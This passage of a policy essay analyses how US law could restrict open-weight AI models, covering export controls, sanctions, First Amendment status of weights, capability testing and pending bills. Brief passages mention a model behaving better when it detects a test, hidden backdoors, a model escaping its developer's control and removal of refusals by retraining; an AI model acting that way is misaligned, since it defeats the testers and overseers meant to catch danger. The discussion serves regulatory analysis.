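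The Harvard Law Review essay calls the order a poor basis for the Anthropic directive because the order's drafters were concerned with imports. That concern counts in favour of using the order to restrict K3. Commerce can act against one company's product or a whole class of products, and it can bind American hosts and businesses that run their own copies.

The order has two weaknesses as a basis for restricting published weights. Its authority comes from IEEPA, so the exception for informational materials applies here too. Commerce would also have to show that the technology poses a risk, which would be harder for a downloaded copy of K3 than it was for Kaspersky's software, because the copy doesn't connect back to its developer. Commerce would have a stronger case against Moonshot's own API, which sends customers' data to the company.

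### Government purchasing

The government has the most freedom when it decides what to buy. An agency can refuse to run DeepSeek on its own systems without showing that the model is too dangerous for everyone else to use. It can also write contracts that bar contractors from using the model on the agency's work.

The government usually needs Congress to impose a condition that covers a contractor's work outside government. In 2018 Congress barred agencies from contracting with companies that used certain Huawei equipment, even if they used it only in work unrelated to the government. Officials would probably need a similar law to stop contractors using Chinese models in unrelated work. Officials can also misuse purchasing powers. Rozenshtein calls the Pentagon's attempt earlier in 2026 to label Anthropic a supply chain risk "legally dubious", and Anthropic was still fighting it in court in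 June.

### The International Trade Commission

Just Security argues that using national security powers to enforce an American company's intellectual property is an abuse of those powers. It says the company should take its complaint to the International Trade Commission (ITC), which investigates unfair imports. The ITC can block infringing imports and order people to stop selling those already in the country. An ITC case would at least give Moonshot a chance to answer the evidence against it, which neither Kratsios's post nor the September advisory did.

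The ITC probably has no power over downloads. Its statute covers imported "articles", and in 2015 a federal appeals court held that the word means physical things. The court ruled that the ITC could not act against digital models of teeth that a Texas company had received from Pakistan and used to print dental aligners. Unless a later court or Congress changes that, the ITC could stop a shipment of servers with K3 installed but not a download of K3.

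Anthropic would also have to identify the right that Moonshot infringed. Copyright law protects human authors, so it may not protect answers that Fable generated. Anthropic could sue in an ordinary court for theft of trade secrets or breach of its terms of service. Winning damages from a company in Beijing would be slow, and wouldn't remove the copies of K3 that people have already downloaded.

### Whether weights are speech

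Even a clear statute has to comply with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. The main precedents come from the 1990s, when the government controlled strong encryption as a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program and learned that he needed a licence. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled for him, two to one, in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*. The majority held that source code was speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It found the licensing scheme unlawful because the rules set no clear standards or firm deadline for officials and did not provide for prompt review by a court. The full court then withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules and the rehearing never produced a decision.

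*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is the firmer precedent. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course. Another federal appeals court agreed that source code was speech but added that the code also makes a computer do something, so the government could regulate what it did under a more lenient test than it would face for banning a book.

People who think weights are not speech say weights lack the expressive quality that persuaded both courts. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that humans use source code to express ideas to one another, whereas weights work mainly as instructions for machines. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, written about a California safety bill in 2024, adds that no human writes or can read the weights.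 On this view, a rule against weights that help people build weapons regulates what the weights do. The article compares such a rule to a ban on fires in a dry year, which is lawful even though it temporarily stops protesters from burning effigies.

On the opposing side, another Lawfare article calls language models "models of expressive activity" because of what they are made from, and argues that they deserve the same protection as speech itself. Barthold argues in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that Americans have a right to receive ideas from any source, and that AI companies make editorial choices when they select training data and set a model's limits. He is writing about what models produce, but a ban on the weights would cut that off too.

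Researchers have a further argument, closer to the reasoning in *Junger*, because they publish modified weights as scientific results and other researchers use software to study what changed. Few people can read weights this way, but the same was true of encryption code. The argument is good for a research model but much weaker for a product like K3, whose weights most customers will never examine.

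### What a court would ask

If a court decides that weights are not speech, almost any reasonable rule will pass. If weights are speech with a practical function, as source code was in *Junger*, the court will apply intermediate scrutiny. The rule must then serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and must not burden speech much more than necessary. If the rule targets a message, the court will apply strict scrutiny, which few rules survive. The government must then show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

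A rule based on dangerous capabilities would most likely face intermediate scrutiny or less, because preventing a biological attack is an important interest and a test of whether a model helps make viruses does not depend on the viewpoints in its output. If officials justified a ban by K3's repetition of Communist Party positions, it would probably face strict scrutiny. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to ask the post office to deliver foreign communist propaganda addressed to them.

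The argument about attackers would also matter legally under intermediate scrutiny, because the government has to show that a rule will reduce the harm in a direct and material way. Meta could argue that delaying its model does little when an equally capable Chinese one is already on ModelScope. The government would have a stronger case if Meta's model were much more capable than the Chinese one.

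Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether model weights are speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, he argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections regardless. The Supreme Court set out such protections for film censorship in 1965, when it held that a censor must decide quickly, bear the burden of proof, and go to court promptly to keep a film off the screen.

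A licensing law for weights could follow the same pattern. Congress would publish the standards, give the agency perhaps 30 days to decide, and let the developer publish the weights unless the agency persuaded a judge to stop it. The June letter to Anthropic included none of these protections. They would burden the government little if courts later held that weights are not speech, and developers would benefit from a deadline in any case. Secrecy would be the hard part, because a developer cannot easily challenge the result of a classified test.

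### Publishing, hosting and use

The First Amendment objection is strongest against a ban on publishing a model. Such a ban stops an American developer before anyone has received the model, and courts are especially suspicious of restraints on speech imposed in advance. Moonshot has no First Amendment rights in China, but Americans who want to download its K3 model could assert their own right to receive it.

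Restrictions on hosts can be easier to defend, depending on what the host does. Hugging Face distributes files, so it can compare itself to a library or a bookshop. A cloud company that runs K3 for customers mainly sells computing, and a court may see that as an ordinary service.

A ban on corporate use would probably be the easiest to defend. An insurer that sorts claims with Qwen is not expressing anything, so a court would probably treat the ban as business regulation. A newspaper that uses the same model to search documents would have a stronger objection, so a ban with no exceptions would be more likely to be struck down.

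In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned. The justices assumed that the First Amendment applied, used intermediate scrutiny and relied on the danger that China would collect Americans' data. The decision helps anyone defending a ban on a Chinese API, but it is less useful for defending a ban on weights run on a private server, because they send no data to China.

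The First Amendment therefore gives the most protection to publication, the stage where a rule has the best chance of keeping a dangerous model from attackers. It gives the least protection to corporate use, but a ban on that use would hardly affect attackers.

### What the president could do without Congress

The table matches each kind of restriction with the authority that officials would most likely use.

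| Restriction | Likely authority | Could the executive act alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Listing a Chinese developer | Export Control Reform Act | Yes, but Americans could still download its weights |
| Stopping foreign access to a closed American model | Export Control Reform Act | It did in June 2026, on a disputed theory |
| Requiring American developers to get a licence to publish weights | Export Control Reform Act, after BIS narrows the exclusion for published files | Possibly, with a serious First Amendment challenge |
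| Sanctions on a Chinese developer | IEEPA | Yes for supplies to it; doubtful for downloads |
| Banning Americans from hosting or using Chinese models | IEEPA and Executive Order 13873 | Possibly, unless weights are informational materials |
| Keeping Chinese models out of government systems | Agencies' purchasing powers | Yes; a ban on contractors' unrelated use needs Congress |
| Warning companies about Chinese models | No special authority | Yes |
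| Safety tests as a condition of entering the American market | No clear authority | Probably not |

Mandatory safety testing is the measure that most clearly requires legislation. The June executive order disclaimed any licensing requirement, and none of the older powers lets an agency set general safety standards for models from every country. Rozenshtein argues that if the government wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress should provide meaningful standards and a defined process. Congress could also decide whether remote access counts as an export, and could exclude model weights from the exception for informational materials, though the First Amendment would still apply.

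Until then, officials have a practical reason to act against companies they can already reach. Anthropic obeyed a letter within hours. Contractors depend on federal money, banks answer to supervisors, and American cloud companies have offices and assets within a court's jurisdiction. Each is likely to comply before anyone tests whether the order is lawful, because a lawsuit may cost more than switching models. Moonshot has much less to lose in an American court, and the case would not involve criminals who have already saved copies of K3.

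## Limiting a rule to dangerous capabilities

Congress could leave most open-weight models alone and restrict only those that tests show to be dangerous. In July, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed testing every sufficiently capable model before release, which would exempt weaker models, such as those from startups and universities. Just Security would make passing these tests a condition of entering the American market and would let officials withdraw a model if later tests found a flaw the first ones missed.

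A capability-based rule is harder to write than an origin-based ban, because somebody has to choose the models to test, decide how far testers may alter them, and set a pass mark.

### Choosing which models to test

Nobody can test every model on Hugging Face, so regulators need a simple way to pick out the few that might be dangerous. Most laws and bills use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A developer can estimate it as six times the number of weights the model uses for each token times the number of training tokens. A model that uses 500 billion weights per token and trains on 40 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, just over the usual American threshold of 10^26. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token to save computing power. A model with a trillion weights that used only 50 billion per token would need about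 1.2 × 10^25 operations to train on the same number of tokens, well below the threshold.

Training compute is only a rough guide to danger, because distillation can make a model more capable than its compute suggests. New York's legislature accounted for this in the first version of its RAISE Act, passed in June 2025, which also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost exceeded $5 million.

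Better training methods also let developers reach the same ability with less compute. The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, handles this badly because officials could raise its threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it. If developers halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations to train in 2026 would take 5 × 10^25 in 2028, and the bill would no longer cover it.

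Test results are a better measure of danger, but officials would need another way to decide which models to test. They could select most models by compute and add any that score near the frontier on ordinary public tests. K3's general scores would have been enough to select it in July, regardless of what Moonshot disclosed about its training.

Setting the pass mark is harder. The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. No test measures that risk directly. K3 sometimes finished a simulated attack on a small company network, and testers would have to judge whether that ability could cause a billion dollars of damage to real, defended networks.

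Testers also need to know what to compare a model with. The bill's definition excludes information that people can find in similar form from "a source other than a foundation model", so Meta could not excuse a dangerous answer by showing that K3 gives the same one. But the bill counts help with weapons only if that help "is not publicly available", and Meta's lawyers could argue that anything K3 can do is public. Comparing new models with existing ones can let a series of small increases in capability pass unnoticed, but ignoring existing models may hold back an American model that gives attackers nothing new. Congress could require the test regardless of what existing models can do, and let officials consider those models when deciding how long to delay a release.

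### Exempting small developers

A thorough test costs about the same no matter who trained the model. If it costs $5 million, it adds 0.25 percent to the cost of a $2 billion model and 10 percent to the cost of a $50 million one. So if the rule covers cheap models too, Techdirt's fear that only the largest companies could afford mandatory testing is reasonable.

The FRONTIER Act's requirements increase with a developer's revenue and AI spending, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. Any developer of a frontier model must publish a report on its capabilities and risks by the time it deploys the model, and must tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must also publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit.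 Only a "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, must hire a licensed organisation to judge whether its safety measures are good enough.

These tiers suit closed developers better than open ones, because revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is when its developer gives it away. A startup could spend $2 billion of its investors' money on an open-weight model, earn $40 million and have to submit only the basic report and notice of any critical incidents, even if its model were the most capable one available to download. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would count a company as a frontier developer only if its revenue exceeded $50 million, which would exclude this startup. An exemption based on a model's compute and test scores would cover universities and small startups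 but not this company.

### Testing a model that users can change

A model's test results can depend on whether it is tested as released or after retraining. OpenAI's gpt-oss scored zero on questions about biological weapons as released but beat human experts after retraining. An open-weight model therefore needs both tests. Testers need the retrained result to judge what a criminal could do with the model, and the release result to judge the risk of accidents, since most businesses will run a model much as they find it.

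Closed models need a different test for misuse. An attacker usually can't retrain them, so testers should try to get round the safeguards with the access an ordinary customer has, including fine-tuning if the developer sells it. A closed model might then pass because its filters work, while an open model with the same underlying ability might fail because users can run it without filters. This compares what attackers could get from each model, though supporters of open weights may call it unfair. An open model could also pass if its developer found a way to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights and the protection survived the testers' retraining.

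Testers need a limit on how hard they try, because with enough money they could teach a large model almost anything. An agency could set a computing budget for the simulated attacker, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. If the agency published that budget, developers could run the same test before deciding whether to release the weights.

The FRONTIER Act also treats releasing the weights of a model already on sale as a "substantial modification" if the release calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Assuming Muse Spark 1.2 was above the compute threshold, Meta would probably have owed one report in August, when it launched the closed model, and another in October, when it published the weights. This partly addresses MacCarthy's complaint about the White House's August framework, which covered only closed models. But Meta could have published the second report on the same day as the weights,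 too late for anyone to act on it.

### Who runs the tests

Government testers can draw on classified intelligence, secure computing facilities and expertise in defending against biological, chemical and nuclear weapons that no company can match, as OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* points out. But they need enough staff. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, says a testing requirement would be only as strong as the capacity of CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. It adds that with only about five frontier laboratories to test, the government could be faster and more independent than a new private industry built from nothing. That argument is weaker if the rule also covers every capable open-weight model from abroad.

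Private testers can hire faster, but somebody has to pay them. The FRONTIER Act would license them as "independent verification organisations", require them to show that they are independent of the AI industry, and have Congress's auditors report on that independence every year. A draft bill from Anthropic would let the laboratories pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator paid that way would still have an incentive to please the laboratory so that it could win next year's contract. Credit-rating agencies had the same incentive before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks selling mortgage securities paid them for their ratings.

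Just Security reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of the federal Securities and Exchange Commission. An AI version could pay well enough to hire experts and could update its tests faster than a government department. But its members would probably include the closed laboratories, which would help write rules for the open models that undercut their prices. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA. Unless Congress set a similar requirement for AI developers, Moonshot or an American startup could choose not to join.

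Whoever runs the tests will want to keep the questions secret, because developers could train a model on published questions and a good question about viruses may be dangerous to publish. But a developer that fails a secret test can't tell whether the test was fair. The agency could publish the kinds of test and the pass marks, and show each developer its own results in confidence. Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order stopping a model would have to state its basis, and the Commerce Secretary would have to justify it at a hearing if the developer asked for one.

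Developers may also try to cheat. A company could submit a harmless version for testing and publish a more capable one, but this is easier to catch with open weights than with a closed model, because anyone can compare the published file with the one the testers examined. Testers would find it harder to catch a model that behaves better when it detects a test, or a developer that understates its compute to stay below the threshold. They would need training records to do so, and a foreign developer would be unlikely to hand them over.

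### Responsibility for modified versions

Products like Harvey's legal model, which is built on K3, raise the question of who should be responsible for a modified version. Dean Ball's model statute makes anyone who fine-tunes a model the developer of the fine-tuned version. European Commission guidelines are more lenient, suggesting that a company takes on a developer's duties once its changes use more than a third of the compute that went into the original model, a threshold few businesses would reach.

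The FRONTIER Act is ambiguous about whether a company that makes small changes to a model above the compute threshold becomes a frontier developer and has to publish a report. The act counts the compute of the original training run together with any fine-tuning "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". This could mean that the company's total includes the compute used to train the original model, or that it includes only the compute the company used itself, in which case it would not have to publish a report.

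If responsibility passed entirely to whoever changed the model, Moonshot would have little reason to make its weights hard to misuse. But a developer that had to answer for every change by strangers would probably stop publishing weights. Responsibility could instead be divided by what each party controls, as Buytaert recommends. The original developer would then answer for changes that a tester could foresee and try, such as removing refusals. A company that added a large collection of virology data would answer for what the model learned from it, and a host would answer for continuing to offer a version it knew had failed.

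Liability could enforce this division without an official approving each release, but only if Congress wrote a workable standard. The Institute for Security and Technology calls such a standard the hardest part of the framework it reviewed, which covered liability for severe harms in a single principle.

### What Europe and the states chose

The EU's AI Act gives open models a partial exemption. Developers of general-purpose models must normally write technical documentation and give information to companies that build on the model. The Act lifts those duties if the developer publishes the model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and information about its architecture and use. The Commission's guidelines define "open-source" strictly, so a licence that makes some users sign a separate commercial agreement does not qualify. K3's licence requires this of large hosts, so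 K3 would probably not be exempt.

The exemption also excludes models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A developer can argue that its model is less capable than expected for its compute, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold because of its abilities. Developers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, try to provoke dangerous behaviour and reduce the risks, whether or not they publish the weights. They carry out or arrange the evaluation themselves and don't need official approval to release the model.

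California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, has no exemption for open weights. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to copy or modify. Developers must publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The law doesn't let California block a release.

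New York's legislature first went further with its 2025 version of the RAISE Act, which would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the act close to California's law. Illinois has since passed a similar law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published frameworks.

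These state laws are most useful for open-weight models before release, when the developer has to explain what it tested and found. Incident reports will reveal less about downloaded copies. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's choices to influence AI policy across the United States and abroad, so the details of enforcement could also matter outside the state.

### The bills in Congress

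Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in June. In the central trade described by *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, large developers would publish safety frameworks, report incidents and undergo audits twice a year, and in return states could not enforce laws about model development for three years. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* lists "release conditions" among the state rules the bill would override, so California could not have required a test before a developer published weights. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), the legal scholar Charlie Bullock called the bill the best federal framework yet proposed but thought that overriding state laws on this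 scale made it worse than nothing.

The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a critic from industry who objected instead to the bill's "aggressive auditing regime and data-sharing requirements".

The FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft. Obernolte and Trahan introduced it on 23 July with four other members (Rep. Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The July version would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only with a new finding. Rep. Trahan's office says no other federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds. These limits would make it harder to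 repeat the June letter to Anthropic, unless Commerce gave a different reason.

A renewable 90-day order suits an open-weight model whose danger will pass once defenders have installed a fix. It suits a lasting danger, such as help with making a virus, less well, because officials would have to justify the order again every 90 days. The word "imminent" is also a problem, because criminals might not misuse a model until a year after its publication, but once it is published, an order could only stop the developer from distributing more copies.

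*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares a revised FRONTIER Act with two new bills. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require an advanced model to be tested by private organisations and then approved before its developer could release it. If Congress applied that requirement to weights, Meta would need permission before publishing its next capable model, whereas under the July FRONTIER bill it could publish unless officials intervened.

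The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone used them, even internally. Models would have to meet government standards. The evaluators could examine an open-weight model well before its release, but only at companies that American officials can enter. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. That could be a heavy burden for a company that publishes weights, because it can't shut down a copy that causes harm. The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. Several generations of open models could be released by then at the recent pace.

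None of these bills is close to becoming law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none of those had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican backer. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

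In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were also negotiating a bill that would require developers to design models to prevent catastrophes and let the federal government block unsafe releases. Companies could challenge a block in court. The senators had not published any text, and Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the main dispute was over who would run the tests.

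### What the laboratories asked for

Anthropic and OpenAI both want Congress to make some testing mandatory, though neither company's detailed proposals deal well with published weights.

In October, Politico obtained a confidential bill that Anthropic had drafted for members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its terms. Registered evaluators would examine laboratories and their models periodically and would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

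This is narrower than Amodei's July proposal, because a periodic evaluation could come after the weights are public. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the draft is weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it already is to stop a dangerous model. An Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft, saying it set out the policies the company had promoted since June. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, after safety advocates objected, the company said it would revise the text.

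*OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI published its own list of proposals on 9 September. The company asked for rules based on capability, with common testing protocols, independent assessment and a mandatory evaluation before deployment of whether a model behaves as intended. It also wanted developers to monitor models for misbehaviour and give prompt notice when one gets round its security controls. OpenAI could monitor ChatGPT in this way but not a copy of gpt-oss on somebody else's server, so only the tests before release would protect people from its open models.

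Stanciuc observes that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind, and that OpenAI's list suits firms with plenty of resources. That is a reason to exempt small models and limit the price of a test, but it doesn't show that the tests are useless. Groups with no models to sell want stricter rules than either company. In a September letter to the Senate, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asked for mandatory independent audits and for safety standards set by the government rather than by AI companies.

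### Models that nobody submits

A foreign developer may ignore the tests. The FRONTIER Act covers any developer "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", which probably includes Moonshot because it sells access to Americans. But its penalties, up to $1 million a day for a missing report, would be hard to collect from a company with few assets in the United States. The July bill puts its duties on developers rather than hosts, so Hugging Face could keep offering K3 even if Moonshot ignored the fines.

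Just Security's condition on market access would fill that gap by binding the hosts. Just Security doesn't expect China to have much ground for complaint, since Beijing requires both foreign and domestic developers to pass a content review before offering their models to the Chinese public. Moonshot might still refuse to cooperate, either because it decides American revenue isn't worth the trouble or because Chinese officials forbid it.

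Testers can download a model once its weights are public, so they don't always need the developer's cooperation. Congress could let an American host submit a foreign model, or have CAISI test any model that many Americans use. Otherwise, a startup could lose access to a harmless model just because its developer never submitted it. But testers would know less about how a foreign developer had trained the model, which would make it harder to rule out a hidden backdoor.

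An American rule still can't reach copies saved abroad. Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global to work, so the Chinese government would have to take part. He thinks it might agree to limited cooperation on AI and biological weapons, because an epidemic would threaten China too. Just Security suggests a neutral international agency whose results every government would accept. Neither arrangement exists, though either would do much more against attackers than an American rule alone.

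### A safe harbour for scheduled releases

Congress could also reward developers for publishing safe models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) argues that businesses choose Chinese models partly because they cannot plan around American open releases, which are voluntary and irregular. American laboratories want an antitrust safe harbour, which would let them work together against distillation and theft without being sued for collusion. The institute, a conservative think tank, proposes granting this protection only to laboratories that publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation.

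This would give startups an American alternative without taking away the Chinese models they already use. It would also avoid most of the constitutional problems with licensing publication, because a laboratory could turn the offer down. The published models would probably be older, since a company would want to earn back its costs first. Publishing older models would also be safer, because defenders would have had time to prepare.

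The trade has two weaknesses. A laboratory that wanted the protection but not the obligation would gain by failing the evaluation, so the evaluators would have to check that it had really tried to pass. Laboratories may also get some of what they want without the trade. The Great American AI Act would extend an existing law that lets companies share information about cyber threats without risking antitrust liability. If Congress also broadened that law to cover distillation, few laboratories would have much reason to accept a publishing schedule.

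### Three models under four rules

Suppose three developers want to release open-weight models in the same month. A university has trained a model with 7 billion weights on 3 trillion tokens, using about 1.3 × 10^23 operations, far below any threshold. An American company has a model close to the frontier, and testers find it acceptable even after they remove its refusals. A foreign company has a model of similar general ability that is dangerously good at hacking, and the company submits nothing to anyone.

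| Rule | University model | American model | Foreign model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blanket ban on open weights | The university cannot publish it | The company cannot publish it | American hosts and businesses cannot use it |
| Origin-based ban | The university publishes it | The company publishes it untested | American hosts and businesses cannot use it |
| Review of closed models only | The university publishes it | The company publishes it untested | Anyone can use it |
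| Capability-based testing | Exempt | The company publishes it after the test, perhaps a month late | American hosts cannot offer it until somebody tests it, and it then fails |

An attacker abroad can download the foreign model under all four rules. The blanket ban is the worst for lawful users because it takes away two harmless models. The origin-based ban and the capability-based rule have almost the same result here, but the origin-based ban is quicker for the American company.

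The origin-based ban and the capability-based rule would have different results if the facts changed. If the foreign model were harmless, the origin-based ban would still keep it from American businesses, while the capability-based rule would let them use it once it met the rule's requirements. If the American model were the dangerous one, its developer could publish it under either the origin-based ban or a review limited to closed models.

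Tests don't have to be perfect to work better than an origin-based ban. A hypothetical year might bring ten capable foreign open-weight models, two of them dangerous, and five American ones, one of them dangerous. An origin-based ban would block the two dangerous foreign models along with eight harmless ones, and would miss the dangerous American model. If testers examined all fifteen, missed one of the three dangerous models and wrongly failed one of the twelve harmless ones, they would also block two dangerous models, but only one harmless one.

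A testing agency short of staff should examine unpublished American models first, because regulators can stop a dangerous one before anyone outside the company has a copy. They can only remove a foreign model from American hosts.
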